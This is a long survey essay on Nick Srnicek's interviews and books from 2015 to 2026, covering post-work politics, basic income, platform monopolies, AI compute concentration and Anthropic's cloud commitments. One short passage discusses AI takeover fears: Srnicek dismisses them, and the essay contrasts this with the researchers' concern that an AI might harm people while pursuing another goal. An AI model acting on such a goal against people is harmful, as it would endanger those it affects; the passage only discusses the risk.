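# Nick Srnicek's interviews and talks on AI, automation and the power of technology companies, 2015 to 2026

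## 2015 to early 2017: the case for welcoming automation

Nick Srnicek (born 1982) is a Canadian political economist at King's College London who writes about work, technology and the power of technology companies. He received a doctorate in international relations from the London School of Economics in 2013 and later taught at City, University of London. Most of his interviews accompany one of four books. In *Inventing the Future* (2015), Srnicek and Alex Williams urge the left to demand the automation of work. *Platform Capitalism* (2017) is about companies whose digital services connect groups of users and turn their activity into data and profit. *After Work* (2023), written with Helen Hester, covers housework and free time. *Silicon Empires* (2025) is about the struggle to control AI.

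Between late 2015 and February 2017, Srnicek presented the argument of *Inventing the Future* on radio, in magazines and in lecture halls, sometimes with Williams. The argument began with a complaint about the left. Srnicek explained it to Chuck Mertz in an interview on 6 February 2016 for the radio programme This is Hell!, transcribed as *A World Free of Work Or No World At All!* (2016). Occupy, the protest movement of 2011, had mobilised millions against inequality, he said, but its members could not agree on what sort of future they wanted. The book was an attempt to propose one.

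### Accelerationism, post-work politics and basic income

Srnicek and Williams had first become known for accelerationism through a 2013 manifesto. Srnicek used the word for the Marxist idea that capitalism builds technology which a society beyond capitalism could use. In *Q&A with Nick Srnicek* (2016), he told Aaron Seward of the magazine Texas Architect that capitalism has given us machines that produce a great deal with very few people, and that the left should build on that power instead of destroying it. Readers often confused this with the ideas of the philosopher Nick Land. In *Interview with Nick Srnicek* (2016), Srnicek said that Land's writing of the 1990s wanted capital to accelerate and human beings to accept being swept along. During the 2016 US election campaign, he told Jakub Dymek in *The radical future has to become a radical present*, an interview for the Polish outlet Krytyka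 Polityczna, that he no longer used the word "accelerate" because people heard it as a call for speed, when he had meant a change of direction.

Post-work politics aims to reduce people's dependence on paid jobs rather than create more jobs. Srnicek distinguished jobs from effort. He wanted to end the need to find an employer in order to survive, not the effort of reading a book or learning an instrument. This goal was more modest than the book's subtitle, *Postcapitalism and a World Without Work*, suggests. He told Mertz that a post-work society would keep money, markets and profit-seeking firms, so it was "not even post-capitalist". He told Seward that the phrase about a world without work was "a bit polemical", since people would still work perhaps 15 or 20 hours a week. Srnicek and Williams also write in the book that their proposals would end neoliberalism, the free-market order of recent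 decades, but leave capitalism in place for the time being.

Universal basic income is a regular payment to everyone, with no test of need and no duty to work. Some on the right also support it, and Srnicek spent a good part of several interviews distinguishing their version from his. In a joint interview with Williams, he told VICE that the free-market economist Milton Friedman wanted to hand out cash and then abolish the welfare state, which would turn public services into markets. Srnicek's version must be enough to live on, reach everyone, and come on top of public healthcare, childcare and pensions. If the payment is too small, it subsidises employers, who can keep paying wages that nobody could live on.

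Srnicek was less consistent about who would receive the basic income. He told VICE that even recent immigrants would get it, no questions asked. But when Dymek pressed him on migration, he replied that the British practice of requiring some years of work before a person can claim benefits would suit a basic income too. That would bring back, at least for migrants, the duty to work that the proposal was supposed to remove.

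### The four demands

Srnicek made the same four proposals almost everywhere: automate as much work as possible, shorten the working week, pay a basic income, and end the work ethic. Robert Wringham's blog post *Inventing the Future* lists all four in its account of a talk that Srnicek and Williams gave in Glasgow in December 2015. The argument on the slides for *Towards a Post-Work World*, Srnicek's talk at the LSE on 25 February 2017, consists entirely of these four proposals.

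The demand for full automation rests partly on forecasts. In *Inventing the Future*, Srnicek and Williams cite estimates that machines could take over between 47 and 80 percent of existing jobs; to VICE, Williams gave 45 percent for the United States and Srnicek 54 percent for Europe. These estimates concern what is technically possible, and the pair treat them as the most a political project could achieve, not as a prediction. A wave of automation should also show in the productivity figures, because if machines replace half the workers in a factory and output stays the same, output per worker doubles. Yet productivity growth had slowed for a decade. Srnicek and Williams answer that cheap labour discourages firms from buying machines, that investment in digital technology takes five to fifteen years to raise productivity, and that the left should want automation whether or not it is already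 happening. The P2P Foundation's notes to a New Economics Foundation podcast quote them making the last point in the book: "We actually want automation."

That answer lets the demand stand even if the data are unfavourable, but it makes the demand somewhat less urgent, because Srnicek usually began with an imminent wave of automation when speaking to general audiences. By September 2016 he was hedging this as well, telling Seward that it might not cause mass unemployment, though many people would have to change jobs.

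Srnicek never expected automation to be complete. Some work stays with people because they are cheaper than machines, as in much of Chinese manufacturing, and he wanted policy to push firms to automate it. Other work stays with people because machines are bad at it, and his examples were creative work and care. In their book, Srnicek and Williams judge the engineering problems in such tasks insurmountable for about two decades, until roughly 2035, but admit that people had recently said the same of self-driving cars. Srnicek also thought most people would not want a robot to raise a child.

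Srnicek's first step in reducing working time was a three-day weekend. He told VICE that full-time employees worked about 47 hours a week in the United States and about 42 in Britain. He wanted to bring this down to 35, then 30, then further. In the book, the demand is for shorter hours with no cut in pay. He thought this was much closer than a basic income, which he told Dymek would not arrive within ten years.

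Finally, the work ethic is the belief that a job gives a person worth and that money has to be earned through suffering. Srnicek's favourite evidence against it was a survey in which only 13 percent of people worldwide felt engaged by their jobs. He told VICE this meant that most people hate their jobs, but the survey doesn't show that, because a person may be neither engaged by a job nor hostile to it. Williams was more cautious in the same conversation and pointed out that people who dislike their work still build an identity on it.

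### Why each demand needs the others

Srnicek and Williams insist that the demands belong together, and a simple example shows why. Suppose a firm has 100 employees on a 40-hour week, and new machines halve the labour it needs, from 4,000 hours a week to 2,000. If the week stays at 40 hours, the firm needs only 50 people. A three-day weekend, with a 32-hour week, would keep about 62 in work and leave the other 38 without a wage. Only a 20-hour week would keep everyone on. Without another source of income, people who lose their jobs to automation are left destitute. Srnicek told Mertz that this already happens under the existing system, where they get only a few meagre benefits that soon expire. The shorter week reduces the job losses, but it also encourages more automation, because with pay unchanged an hour of labour costs the firm a quarter more.

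A basic income without automation also fails, but for a different reason. If nobody has to take a job to survive, fewer people will clean, carry and pack at today's wages, and that work still has to be done. Srnicek told Dymek that employers would have to pay more for dirty and dangerous jobs. In the book, he and Williams add that once the worst jobs become expensive, firms have a reason to mechanise them. They describe this as a positive-feedback loop between basic income and automation.

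The loop does not work for care, where they doubt that machines can or should take over. Srnicek suggested to VICE that a basic income would at last pay the stay-at-home parent. But it would also pay the same amount to a parent who did none of the caring, so it does not settle who does this work. He conceded that society would have to raise that question separately if the old division between men and women was not to return.

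The book gives a historical reason for including the work ethic. Presidents Nixon and Carter both tried to pass a form of guaranteed income in the 1970s. According to Srnicek and Williams, the attempts failed mainly because the working poor, who stood to gain, did not want the stigma of being welfare recipients, a fear that racial prejudice made worse. On this reading, no government can introduce a basic income until voters stop judging each other by their jobs, which helps explain why Srnicek thought the change would take decades.

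### Danaher on bargaining power

John Danaher, a sympathetic reader, offered the most useful early criticism in *Demanding a Post-Work World* (2015). He starts with the book's account of technological unemployment, which relies on the Marxist notion of a surplus population, people whose work is needed only occasionally or not at all. Danaher accepts that this group is probably growing and that technology is partly responsible. One sign is the "natural" rate of unemployment in rich countries, which rose from 1 or 2 percent in the 1950s and 1960s to about 5.5 percent in the United States by 2015. He is more critical of the book's history, and calls its picture of self-sufficient peasants before capitalism "an ahistorical fiction".

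Danaher agrees with most of the four demands but doubts that they fit together. Srnicek and Williams want to automate everything they can and also to strengthen labour. But a strike works because the employer needs the strikers. When London's train drivers walk out, the trains stop, which immediately puts pressure on management. If the trains drove themselves, a drivers' strike would no longer create that pressure.

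Danaher could find no discussion of this in the book, but the last chapter does discuss it, and with the same example: Boris Johnson, then mayor of London, had said openly that automation should break the rail union. Srnicek and Williams reply that automation moves the economy's weak points without removing them. They argue that a handful of technicians can halt an automated factory, programmers can strike where drivers once did, and people with no workplace can block roads, as unemployed Argentines did, or refuse to pay rent. This is only a partial answer, because power once held by a whole workforce would pass to a few well-paid specialists, who may have little reason to use it for the workers machines replaced.

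Srnicek gave two further replies in interviews, neither made to Danaher directly. He told Dymek that a basic income means "you can strike indefinitely", though that helps only workers whom the employer still needs. He also pointed to the dockers' union on the American west coast, which had used its strength for decades to control how ports adopted machinery, and had kept wages up. But the dockers bargained while the ports still depended on them, and the book acknowledges that they hold an unusually strong position. If their case is a model, labour has to win a basic income and a shorter week before automation has gone far, but Srnicek did not expect a basic income within ten years.

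Srnicek made a remark to Dymek, on another subject, that is perhaps a better reply to Danaher. He said that when everyone receives a benefit, everyone has a reason to defend it. A majority of voters could then protect a basic income even after strikes had lost their force. This would answer Danaher for a country that already has a basic income, but it does not explain how people whose labour nobody needs would win one.

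Danaher also found the goal vague. Srnicek and Williams promise emancipation, but "emancipation to do what exactly?" In interviews, Srnicek answered by pointing to people who already live without work. He told Dymek that pensioners volunteer and look after grandchildren, and he told Seward about a Spanish civil servant who did no work for six years, drew his salary and became an expert on Spinoza. The pensioners are better evidence because there are many of them, though they have a working life behind them and nobody thinks less of them for stopping. By the LSE talk, the fourth demand had changed from ending the work ethic to "an ethic of play", which at least gives a positive name to what should replace the work ethic.

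### Who would own the machines

If employers can replace workers with machines, much depends on who owns the machines. Srnicek said very little about this in the interviews. He told VICE that capitalism is built for profit and that human needs come second, and he called for a strong political movement. He did not say whether that movement should take over the machines or leave them with the companies. There is nothing about ownership in the LSE slides either.

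His remarks on related subjects imply that the existing owners would stay and firms would still seek profit. The loop between wages and automation depends on profit-seeking firms comparing the price of a worker with the price of a robot and then buying the robot. The public would get its share through the state. Srnicek told Dymek that he wanted to tax capital more than income, and he saw central government as the body that taxes the wealthiest and passes the money on. He gave no figure for the payment or the tax in these conversations.

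Seward asked how to get the wealthiest to give up their power, which Srnicek called "the million dollar question". He answered that the left should be patient and follow the example of free-market thinkers, who were a small minority in the 1930s and spent four decades developing ideas and policy proposals until governments adopted them. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because those thinkers' proposals suited the owners of capital, and a movement that intends to tax the same owners cannot expect their help.

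Srnicek and Williams warn in the book that under present conditions the gains from automation will go to "their wealthy owners", and that a basic income introduced tomorrow would almost certainly be set below the poverty line. Yet their four demands redistribute time, money and esteem but leave property ownership unchanged. e-flux, in *Demeaning the future*, reported an attack in Mute magazine which argued that the supposed transition beyond capitalism preserves existing property relations. *Fear and hope in an age of mass automation*, an academic paper sympathetic to the hope of less and better work, also stresses changes in ownership and rejects the idea that automation alone can fulfil that hope.

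Owning a share of the machines gives people a claim on the income from them. Without that claim, people who live on a tax-funded payment have to win the argument over its size repeatedly, against owners who grow richer as automation proceeds and no longer fear a strike.

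## Late 2017 to 2024: from automation to the ownership of AI

In *Technology, capitalism, and the future of the left*, an interview published in the British journal Renewal in March 2018, Srnicek admitted to the historian Lise Butler that he and Williams never talked about ownership while writing *Inventing the Future*, and had not talked about it enough since. He now thought it "absolutely crucial". Butler had asked whether dividends on company shares, instead of taxes, could fund a basic income. Srnicek approved of such proposals, and said that what really frightened capitalists in the 1970s was workers strong enough to push for ownership and control. One of his examples was Sweden's Meidner plan, which would have made companies issue shares to funds under union control.

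By then he was also asking who should own the technology companies. On 30 August 2017 he had published an article in The Guardian, *We need to nationalise Google, Facebook and Amazon. Here’s why*. ChatGPT, which brought AI to a mass public, came out more than five years later, in November 2022.

### What a platform is

Srnicek calls those three companies platforms. He explains the term most plainly in *Bigger Than the USSR*, a 2019 interview with Tobias Haberkorn for the Los Angeles Review of Books. A platform is an intermediary between two or more groups. A shopping mall is an old example, since it brings shops and customers together, and Facebook does the same for users, advertisers and software developers. A carmaker is not a platform, because it buys parts, builds cars and sells them, and its suppliers and customers do not depend on each other the way Uber's drivers and riders do. Uber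 cannot attract either group without the other.

This dependence tends to produce monopolies. Each new member makes the platform more useful to the others, which economists call a network effect. People who dislike Facebook join it anyway because their friends and family are there, and a new rival has little to offer them. The owner can also record everything the groups do with each other, because they interact through its platform. Srnicek expected manufacturers to copy the model. Siemens and General Electric were spending billions on software to connect the machines in factories, and he compared what the winner would own to an app store that every other manufacturer would have to use.

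### AI takeover, monopoly and the winter that did not come

Srnicek applied this thinking to AI in *Beyond Endless Winter* (2018), a conversation with Artem Gureev held in October 2017 and published the following February. Gureev asked whether any great technological break was near. Srnicek named machine learning and attempts to build a more general AI, but he was not worried about an AI taking over the world and wiping out humanity. He thought it self-important of humans to assume that a superhuman AI would care enough to eliminate them. This is a better reply to the fear shown in films than to the one researchers usually describe, in which an AI harms people while pursuing some other goal, whether or not it cares about them.

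He said "the more real threat" was the monopolistic use of AI. A few companies had the money, experts and data to build the best systems, which would give them economic and political power.

In the same answer he thought another AI winter, a period when progress stalls and funding dries up, was quite possible. Existing systems did one task well but failed at others. Their training relied on backpropagation, a decades-old method that repeatedly adjusts a network's internal settings to reduce its errors, and he thought researchers were getting less and less out of it. Siemens and General Electric were struggling to carry a success in one industry over to another. The prediction fits awkwardly with the warning about monopoly, because control of a technology that is about to stall would not be worth very much.

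The AI winter did not come. Backpropagation still trains the leading models, and a single model can now translate, write software and answer medical questions. Srnicek had thought the technique did not allow this kind of transfer. He underestimated what an old method could do with far more computing power.

### The forecast of March 2018

In the Renewal interview, Srnicek treated AI as something every company would soon need, and he did not mention an AI winter. He told Butler that a machine-learning algorithm has to train on a great deal of data before it can do its task, so only companies that already have the data can build good AI. Those companies are the large platforms, which have spent years collecting it. He also saw AI as a general-purpose technology, useful far beyond search engines and social media. He therefore expected a few companies to own AI and rent it to everyone else. One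 or two suppliers would dominate, most likely Amazon and Google, at least in the West. He saw signs of this in Google, Amazon, Facebook and Alibaba becoming "AI-first" companies, and he thought they were aiming at dominance in five or ten years.

Renting did become the business model. Companies and individuals now pay by subscription or by use for models that run in a supplier's data centre. Open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are an exception that he did not discuss with Butler. He was less accurate about which companies would lead. Google is among today's leaders, but so are OpenAI and Anthropic, which he did not mention, and Amazon matters more for the computing power it rents out than for its own models.

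The mistake comes from treating user data as the real barrier to entry. OpenAI and Anthropic both entered the field without a large platform that had collected years of user records.

### From data to computing power

Srnicek was changing that step well before the newcomers became famous. In an interview on 31 October 2019 with DigiLabour (2019), a Brazilian publication on digital work, he said that cloud platforms, which rent out computing over the internet, were growing fastest, and that Amazon was already in effect a cloud company. He saw the cloud merging with what he called AI as a service. His list of companies able to offer it worldwide had grown to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Alibaba, with perhaps a few others. He also thought that advertising platforms were reaching the limits of their market. This was wrong, at least for Facebook's owner, Meta, whose advertising revenue more than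 doubled over the next five years.

Data was still a large part of this account. Srnicek told DigiLabour that recent trade agreements guaranteed the free flow of data across borders, which in practice meant that data flowed to the United States. A Chinese company had given Zimbabwe facial recognition technology in return for access to the data the technology gathered. He argued that poorer countries were handing over data and renting the services that richer countries built with it, with no hope of catching up.

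The clearest break came in *Data, Compute, Labour*, an essay for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. Srnicek (2020) argued that monopoly in AI depends at least as much on compute and skilled workers as on data. Amazon, Microsoft and Google spent $73.5 billion on capital investment in 2019, and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, spent nearly £400 million on staff and related costs in 2018. These advantages reinforce each other. A company with more chips can run more experiments and retrain its models faster, so its products improve sooner and attract more users. The chips also attract researchers, who want to try ideas that a university cannot afford to test.

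According to the essay, the computing power used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. This figure counts against his earlier prediction. A 300,000-fold increase is about 18 doublings, which take a little over five years at that pace, so almost all of the growth had happened by October 2017, when he told Gureev that the technique was giving dwindling results.

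His first published remarks on ChatGPT seem to date from 28 April 2023, in an interview with Norbert Morvan titled *Platform Capitalism*, like his book. Asked what ChatGPT would change, he said that AI made companies want more data, but that the largest all had immense quantities of it by now and computing power had become scarcer. GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, had reportedly cost more than $100 million, much of it for hardware, and only the top companies could pay for data centres on that scale. They could therefore set the terms on which everyone else used and developed AI. He called his attention to hardware "one of the big shifts I've made in my own thinking" since the book. He had already published this view nearly three years earlier, so ChatGPT cannot have caused the shift.

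The new version of the argument explains the AI start-ups better. The notes to a 2026 podcast, The Blockchain Socialist's *AI, Empire, and the Left's Missing Voice w/ Nick Srnicek*, describe them as still dependent on the incumbents' infrastructure. A start-up can do without a platform's store of user data if a cloud company supplies the computing power. On this reading, Amazon does collect rent from AI, as Srnicek predicted, though much of it comes from other companies' models.

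### Public data and public platforms

The remedy Srnicek proposed to Butler depended on the older view. He argued that if a company such as Google trains an algorithm on publicly owned patient records to judge whether a tumour is likely to be cancerous, the public should also own the algorithm. Google would be an "algorithmic factory", paid a fee for turning raw data into something useful but with no claim on the product.

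In the 2020 essay he warned that opening up data could backfire, since the largest companies would get more free material while everyone else would still train their models on Amazon's servers. His own proposal partly avoids this problem, because the public would keep the finished algorithm instead of giving the data away. But the public would still have to rent servers, and a provider with few competitors can charge what it likes. The proposal also suits medical records, which a health service can withhold, much better than text on the open web, which AI companies can collect without asking a public owner.

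Srnicek also wanted to change who owned the platforms, but he became more cautious about this than the Guardian headline suggests. He described to Gureev a Twitter that its users would own and manage. By 2018 he was saying that public ownership could also be local or regional, and that it got harder as companies got larger. London's transport authority could run its own Uber, he said, but a search engine would be harder and a global AI company harder still. He told Haberkorn that old nationalisations took over a single industry in one country, whereas Amazon spans retail, logistics and cloud computing and operates across many jurisdictions. By October 2019 he thought that nationalising something like Google generally made no sense. He preferred to consider the parts of such companies separately and build public alternatives to them, such as a regional cloud that would give European researchers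 computing power without Amazon.

He added that a public platform must be protected from the surveillance state. As a precedent, he cited the postal service, which governments often own even though the law forbids them to open letters at will. Encryption would add a technical barrier to the legal one.

His favourite working example was Ride Austin, a non-profit taxi app in Texas. Uber and Lyft had left Austin after failing to meet local rules, and several non-profits replaced them. He told Morvan that six people built the Ride Austin app in four weeks with donations from local technology workers, and that it paid drivers better than Uber had. Then Uber and Lyft lobbied the state to change the law, came back and used investors' money to offer very cheap rides. Ride Austin lost about 70 percent of its passengers, he told Haberkorn, and eventually closed. Srnicek concluded that a government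 can build such a service but must also restrict the large companies, which most governments are unwilling to do.

We can learn little about AI from this example, because six people can write a taxi app in a month, while GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. Even Ride Austin ran partly on services from Amazon.

### Benanav: machines or slow growth?

While his interest in AI moved towards monopoly, Srnicek kept arguing that capitalism could not supply enough decent work. He told Butler that a country could have either high productivity and high unemployment or, like Britain, low productivity, low wages and plenty of jobs, most of them terrible. Neither was attractive, he argued, so policy should reduce people's reliance on jobs.

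The economic historian Aaron Benanav, in *Automation and the Future of Work 1* (2019), agreed with Srnicek and Williams that good jobs are scarce but disagreed about the cause. He counted them among the left-wing members of a broad group who blame runaway technology. Whether better machines destroy jobs depends on how fast output grows. If output per worker rises by 3 percent a year and output by 5 percent, employment grows by about 2 percent. If output growth falls to 1 percent and output per worker keeps rising at the same rate, employment shrinks by about 2 percent a year. Benanav argues that this is roughly what happened, as ordinary technical progress continued while the world economy slowed.

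Benanav also questions how alarming the famous forecasts are. Srnicek and Williams had used an estimate that 47 percent of American jobs are at high risk. Benanav compares it with a later study by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which put the share at 14 percent across its members, with major changes to another 32 percent. By one count, 57 percent of the jobs people did in the 1960s no longer exist, so even the higher estimate need not mean a break with the past. In the sequel, *Automation and the Future of Work 2*, Benanav allows that new technology may play a secondary part, but he argues that the main problem is that the wider economy creates too few jobs to replace the ones it loses.

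Srnicek had already said much of this. He told Gureev that growth, productivity, wages and profits had all been slowing since the 1970s, and challenged admirers of capitalism to explain why. The productivity slowdown was already a problem for the forecasts in *Inventing the Future*. The choice he described between unemployment and bad jobs also depends on slow growth, since a country could have both high productivity and full employment if its output rose fast enough.

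He also knew that fears of automation return every twenty years or so. He told Butler that people who mock these fears forget that the threatened jobs do vanish. Manufacturing work disappeared, he said, and service jobs replaced it after a painful change. This is a fair point about the people who lose their jobs, but it supports Benanav on the total number of jobs, because new work did appear while the economy was growing.

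The two also disagree about what should be done. Benanav (2020), in an interview about *Automation and the Future of Work*, said that people could create the world the automation theorists want without waiting for automation, by reorganising and sharing out the remaining work. He regards basic income as a consolation prize for a movement that loses. In the New Left Review article he adds that society must break the link between profit and income as well as between work and income. This returns to the question of ownership, which *Inventing the Future* had left out.

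Some of Benanav's evidence is now out of date, such as his 2019 statement that digital assistants translated documents too poorly to work without human help. But later improvements in AI do not change his explanation of the preceding decades, and he accepted that a breakthrough might come at any time.

### *After Work*: why machines at home saved no time

In these years Srnicek also tried to correct post-work politics, whose supporters talked about paid jobs, often men's jobs. He and Helen Hester looked at total working time across countries and found that about 45 percent of it was unpaid cooking, cleaning and looking after people. He told Butler in 2018 that their book would come out the next year, but it appeared in 2023, as *After Work*.

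Housework is an awkward case for anyone who hopes that automation will free people's time. Automation has not done so in paid work because employers use machines to get more profit out of a working day, not to shorten it, as Srnicek wrote for the think tank Autonomy. At home there is no employer to take the gain, yet the hours of housework per person barely changed over the twentieth century, despite the washing machine and the dishwasher. The notes to podcasts on *After Work* present this as central to the book. Novara Media's *We Were Promised Robot Butlers* (July 2023) remarks that nobody has managed to automate folding the laundry, and Cosmonaut refers to "Cowan's paradox", after Ruth Schwartz Cowan, the historian who studied the problem.

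During a visit to Buenos Aires, Srnicek gave Karina Niebla (2024) three reasons why household appliances had not reduced the average time spent on housework. Standards rose as washing became easier, and people began to expect clean clothes every day. Work that neighbours had once done together, such as laundry, passed to a housewife working alone with a machine. Manufacturers also designed appliances for single households, although a shared laundry could have used the same equipment more efficiently. While the average stayed flat, he said, women in most countries have cut their unpaid hours over the last 40 or 50 years and men have added a few.

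This limits what automation can achieve in his politics. Machines save time only if people also control the standards and share the work, so automation can no longer come first, as it did in the four demands. He and Hester still wanted some automation. Care workers had told them that machines could take over tasks such as sorting an old person's medication, leaving more time for the person. But the proposals he listed for DigiLabour in 2019 were mostly about organisation: doing domestic work collectively, designing buildings around generous shared spaces, letting workers lead the development of care technology, and deliberately controlling expectations.

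Platforms had meanwhile entered the home too. Srnicek told Luci Cavallero in *Entrevista a Helen Hester y Nick Srnicek* (2024) that domestic technology had changed little since about 1960, and that the biggest change of the last 50 years was probably digital, in the form of apps for ordering meals, cleaners and carers. The Wages for Housework movement of the 1970s had demanded pay for this work, hoping the cost would bring down capitalism. Much of the work is now paid, and capitalism has survived. Richer households pay other people to do their chores, and those workers then do the same chores unpaid in their own homes.

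He also said his aim differed from that of governments that want less unpaid work. Britain helps parents with childcare costs only if they have a job, because the purpose is to get more people into employment. Srnicek wanted the hours saved to become free time, which for him includes control over when and how people work. Hester told Daniel Álvaro, another of the interviewers, that people sometimes wrongly reduce post-work politics to a shorter working week, a basic income and full automation, which are three of the four things Srnicek used to demand.

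In the same interview Srnicek answered a question he had left open in 2015, which was who would do the caring. He said everyone would have to do a fair share. Somebody who now looks after an elderly partner day and night would do less, and a banker who pays others to look after his children and parents would do more. He said markets could not arrange this and it would take economic planning. He did not say what would happen to a banker who refused. That question is especially hard for Srnicek because the basic income he had campaigned for was meant to carry no duty to work.

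## 2025 and 2026: why AI strengthens the largest companies

After the work on housework, Srnicek returned to technology companies with *Silicon Empires*. He discussed the book with Tamim Asey on the podcast Intelligence Explosion in October 2025, just before it came out. The notes to that episode, *Inside the Silicon Empires*, list compute monopolies and how an AI bubble might burst among the topics. The Dig, a left-wing American podcast, released the 144-minute episode *Silicon Empires w/ Nick Srnicek* on 26 January 2026. The fullest record of what he said is his second appearance on The Blockchain Socialist. That episode is undated, but Srnicek knew of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, spoke of GPT-6 as still to come, and mentioned a Maine law on data centres as a week or two old, so he was probably speaking in the spring of 2026.

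### The argument against disruption

Srnicek started from the stock reply that defenders of Big Tech give to complaints about monopoly. They say each great change in technology topples the dominant companies, as the personal computer ended IBM's hold on computing. In their view, AI will do the same to Google and Amazon, so nobody needs to worry about their size.

Srnicek called this "plain wrong". Building AI takes data, compute and money, and the incumbents already have more of these than anyone else. He described them as "table stakes", the minimum needed to compete. OpenAI and Anthropic had entered the market, but they relied heavily on the big companies to do so. His main example of an incumbent that survived was Google. Most of its income comes from advertisements next to search results, and many people expected chatbots to replace search. Google added AI to its search engine and became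 one of the three companies with the most capable models.

The dependence is easier to see in the AI stack, the layers an AI service rests on. *AI interregnum*, Toni Čerkez's (2026) review of the book in the journal Radical Philosophy, sets out the four layers Srnicek uses. The bottom layer is chips, where Nvidia has up to 92 percent of the market for graphics processing units (GPUs), the usual chips for AI. The next is data centres, where Microsoft, Amazon and Google hold about 64 percent of the cloud market. The model layer is far more crowded, with as many as 96 organisations releasing a model in 2023, and the application layer is the most competitive and the least stable. An application company pays for a model, the model's developer pays for data centres, and the data centres' owners buy chips, so money flows down to the layers with the fewest sellers.

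A review in Public Seminar (2026) summarises the different ways companies exploit their positions. Amazon follows what Srnicek calls an infrastructure strategy, renting computing to as many users as possible, whichever model they run. OpenAI tries to attract a mass public with the best general model, while Google adapts AI tools to specific industries. Large companies can also absorb a challenger without buying it. They fund it, or they hire away its staff, which avoids a merger review. Srnicek calls this "control without ownership". According to Čerkez, Amazon, Google and Microsoft supplied two-thirds of the $27 billion invested in AI in 2023.

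Čerkez is favourable and raises no objection to the argument, although a defender of Big Tech could cite those 96 organisations as evidence of competition. Srnicek's point about dependence already answers that objection, because competition among organisations that depend on the largest companies does not threaten those companies. Public Seminar's reading of the book is more cautious than Srnicek was in the interview. On that reading, what looks like a new oligarchy is a fragile arrangement between technology companies and the state, and who will control AI is still an open question.

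### Google and Anthropic

Srnicek told The Blockchain Socialist that Google was the clearest case of vertical integration, in which one company owns several layers of the stack. Its laboratory DeepMind builds the Gemini models, which Google runs in its own data centres and uses in its search engine, its chatbot and services for particular industries. Google has also designed its own AI chips, called TPUs, for a decade. Srnicek said that, by many accounts, these match Nvidia's on cost and performance. He had read an estimate that Google had more compute than any other company, though he warned that the real figures are not public.

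A company that owns every layer can fit the layers to each other, for example by designing a model to suit the memory and speed of the chip it will run on. Srnicek saw the benefit in inference (running a finished model to answer requests), which Google does quickly and cheaply. Anthropic could not tailor its models to one chip because it relied on a mixture of Google's TPUs, Amazon's chips and Nvidia's GPUs. It was also short of compute, it was limiting how much its customers could use, and prices were rising. The day before the recording, a plan to remove its coding tool, Claude Code, from one of the subscription tiers had caused an outcry.

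This explains why Anthropic had to ration its service, but not why its models were so good. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (June 2026) described Anthropic as leading the AI race, though perhaps not for long. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had the top-ranked public models. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta were not ahead, despite having plenty of data, compute and money. Srnicek's list covers what a company needs to compete, but not everything it needs to win. His 2020 essay had also counted skilled workers among the sources of monopoly. His 2026 list left them out, though they were probably a large part of the two newcomers' advantage.

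Anthropic responded to its shortage of compute by renting more. Its funding announcement of May 2026, published by the Singaporean state investor GIC (2026), lists new agreements for up to five gigawatts of capacity from Amazon, another five from Google and the chip company Broadcom, and access to GPUs in SpaceX's data centres. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The announcement also describes Claude as the first frontier model available on all three of the largest clouds. Using several kinds of chip therefore has an advantage that Srnicek left out, because a company with three suppliers can bargain with each and reach the customers of all three.

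### Switching models

Srnicek joked that *Silicon Empires* was *Platform Capitalism* 2.0, but with "no platforms and far less capitalism". He explained the "no platforms" part, and "far less capitalism" probably refers to governments' growing role in the industry, which takes up much of the book.

People stay on a platform partly because other users are there, but most AI companies don't have this advantage. A person who uses Claude gains little when other people use it too, and Srnicek said that when a company releases a better model, everybody switches to it. AI companies wanted to become more like platforms but had not yet managed to.

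They were therefore looking for a lasting advantage in data, though not the kind that social media companies collect. In pre-training, a model learns from material scraped from the internet, which every serious competitor already has. In post-training, developers train it further on narrower material. That material had mostly been code and mathematics, and Srnicek credited this further training with much of the past year's progress. He expected biology, health and financial services to come next. A company with exclusive access to specialised data in one of these fields can build something its rivals cannot copy by scraping the web.

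Srnicek had spent several years shifting his argument from data towards computing power, and this brought data back into it. It also weakens the claim that incumbents start with an advantage in data, because records of searches and clicks are little help in teaching a model to do accounts. A bank or hospital with more useful data can sell it to a start-up as easily as to Google.

Srnicek worried more about personal data than he had in the era of social media. People ask chatbots about their health, travels and work, which creates a more detailed profile than advertisers ever had. Social networks used their profiles to choose advertisements, but an AI company can use them to shape advice about almost anything. He also feared that these profiles would tie people to one company's products and end the free switching he had described, since a new model would start without a profile of the user.

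Anthropic's accounts confirm that customers can leave easily. The company filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. Sebastian Herrera and Jeremy Kahn (2026) calculated in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80 percent of the company's $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay according to use. Many of their contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has been offering them lower prices to move to multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum, whereas a platform would keep its customers without a discount.

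### Who gets Anthropic's money

Anthropic has much less freedom to leave its own suppliers. An amended filing of 2 November puts its future commitments at $895.4 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), a newsletter article, lists what Anthropic has promised the big cloud companies. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes the terms, including those with SpaceX, which owns the rival AI developer xAI.

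| Supplier | Amount | Period | When Anthropic can leave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | to July 2033 | only after a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | to April 2036 | only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | to June 2033 | after a serious breach, or for capacity Microsoft has not delivered |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | into 2029 | on 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

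Anthropic owes the first three amounts whether or not it uses the capacity. They come to $276.2 billion, or 31 percent of the total. Spread evenly over the contracts' terms, that is about $34 billion a year, half of what Anthropic would earn annually at its third-quarter pace. Google gets its minimum even if every Gemini user moves to Claude. These contracts are the best evidence for Srnicek's thesis, and they fit his 2018 forecast that a few companies would rent out AI.

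The other $619 billion is weaker evidence, because much of it goes to companies outside Big Tech. Besides SpaceX, the suppliers include newer cloud companies such as Nscale and Lambda, and Anthropic also leases chips. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the total is conditional or can be cancelled. Anthropic clearly depends on the owners of chips and data centres, but they are now a larger group than the five companies Srnicek usually means.

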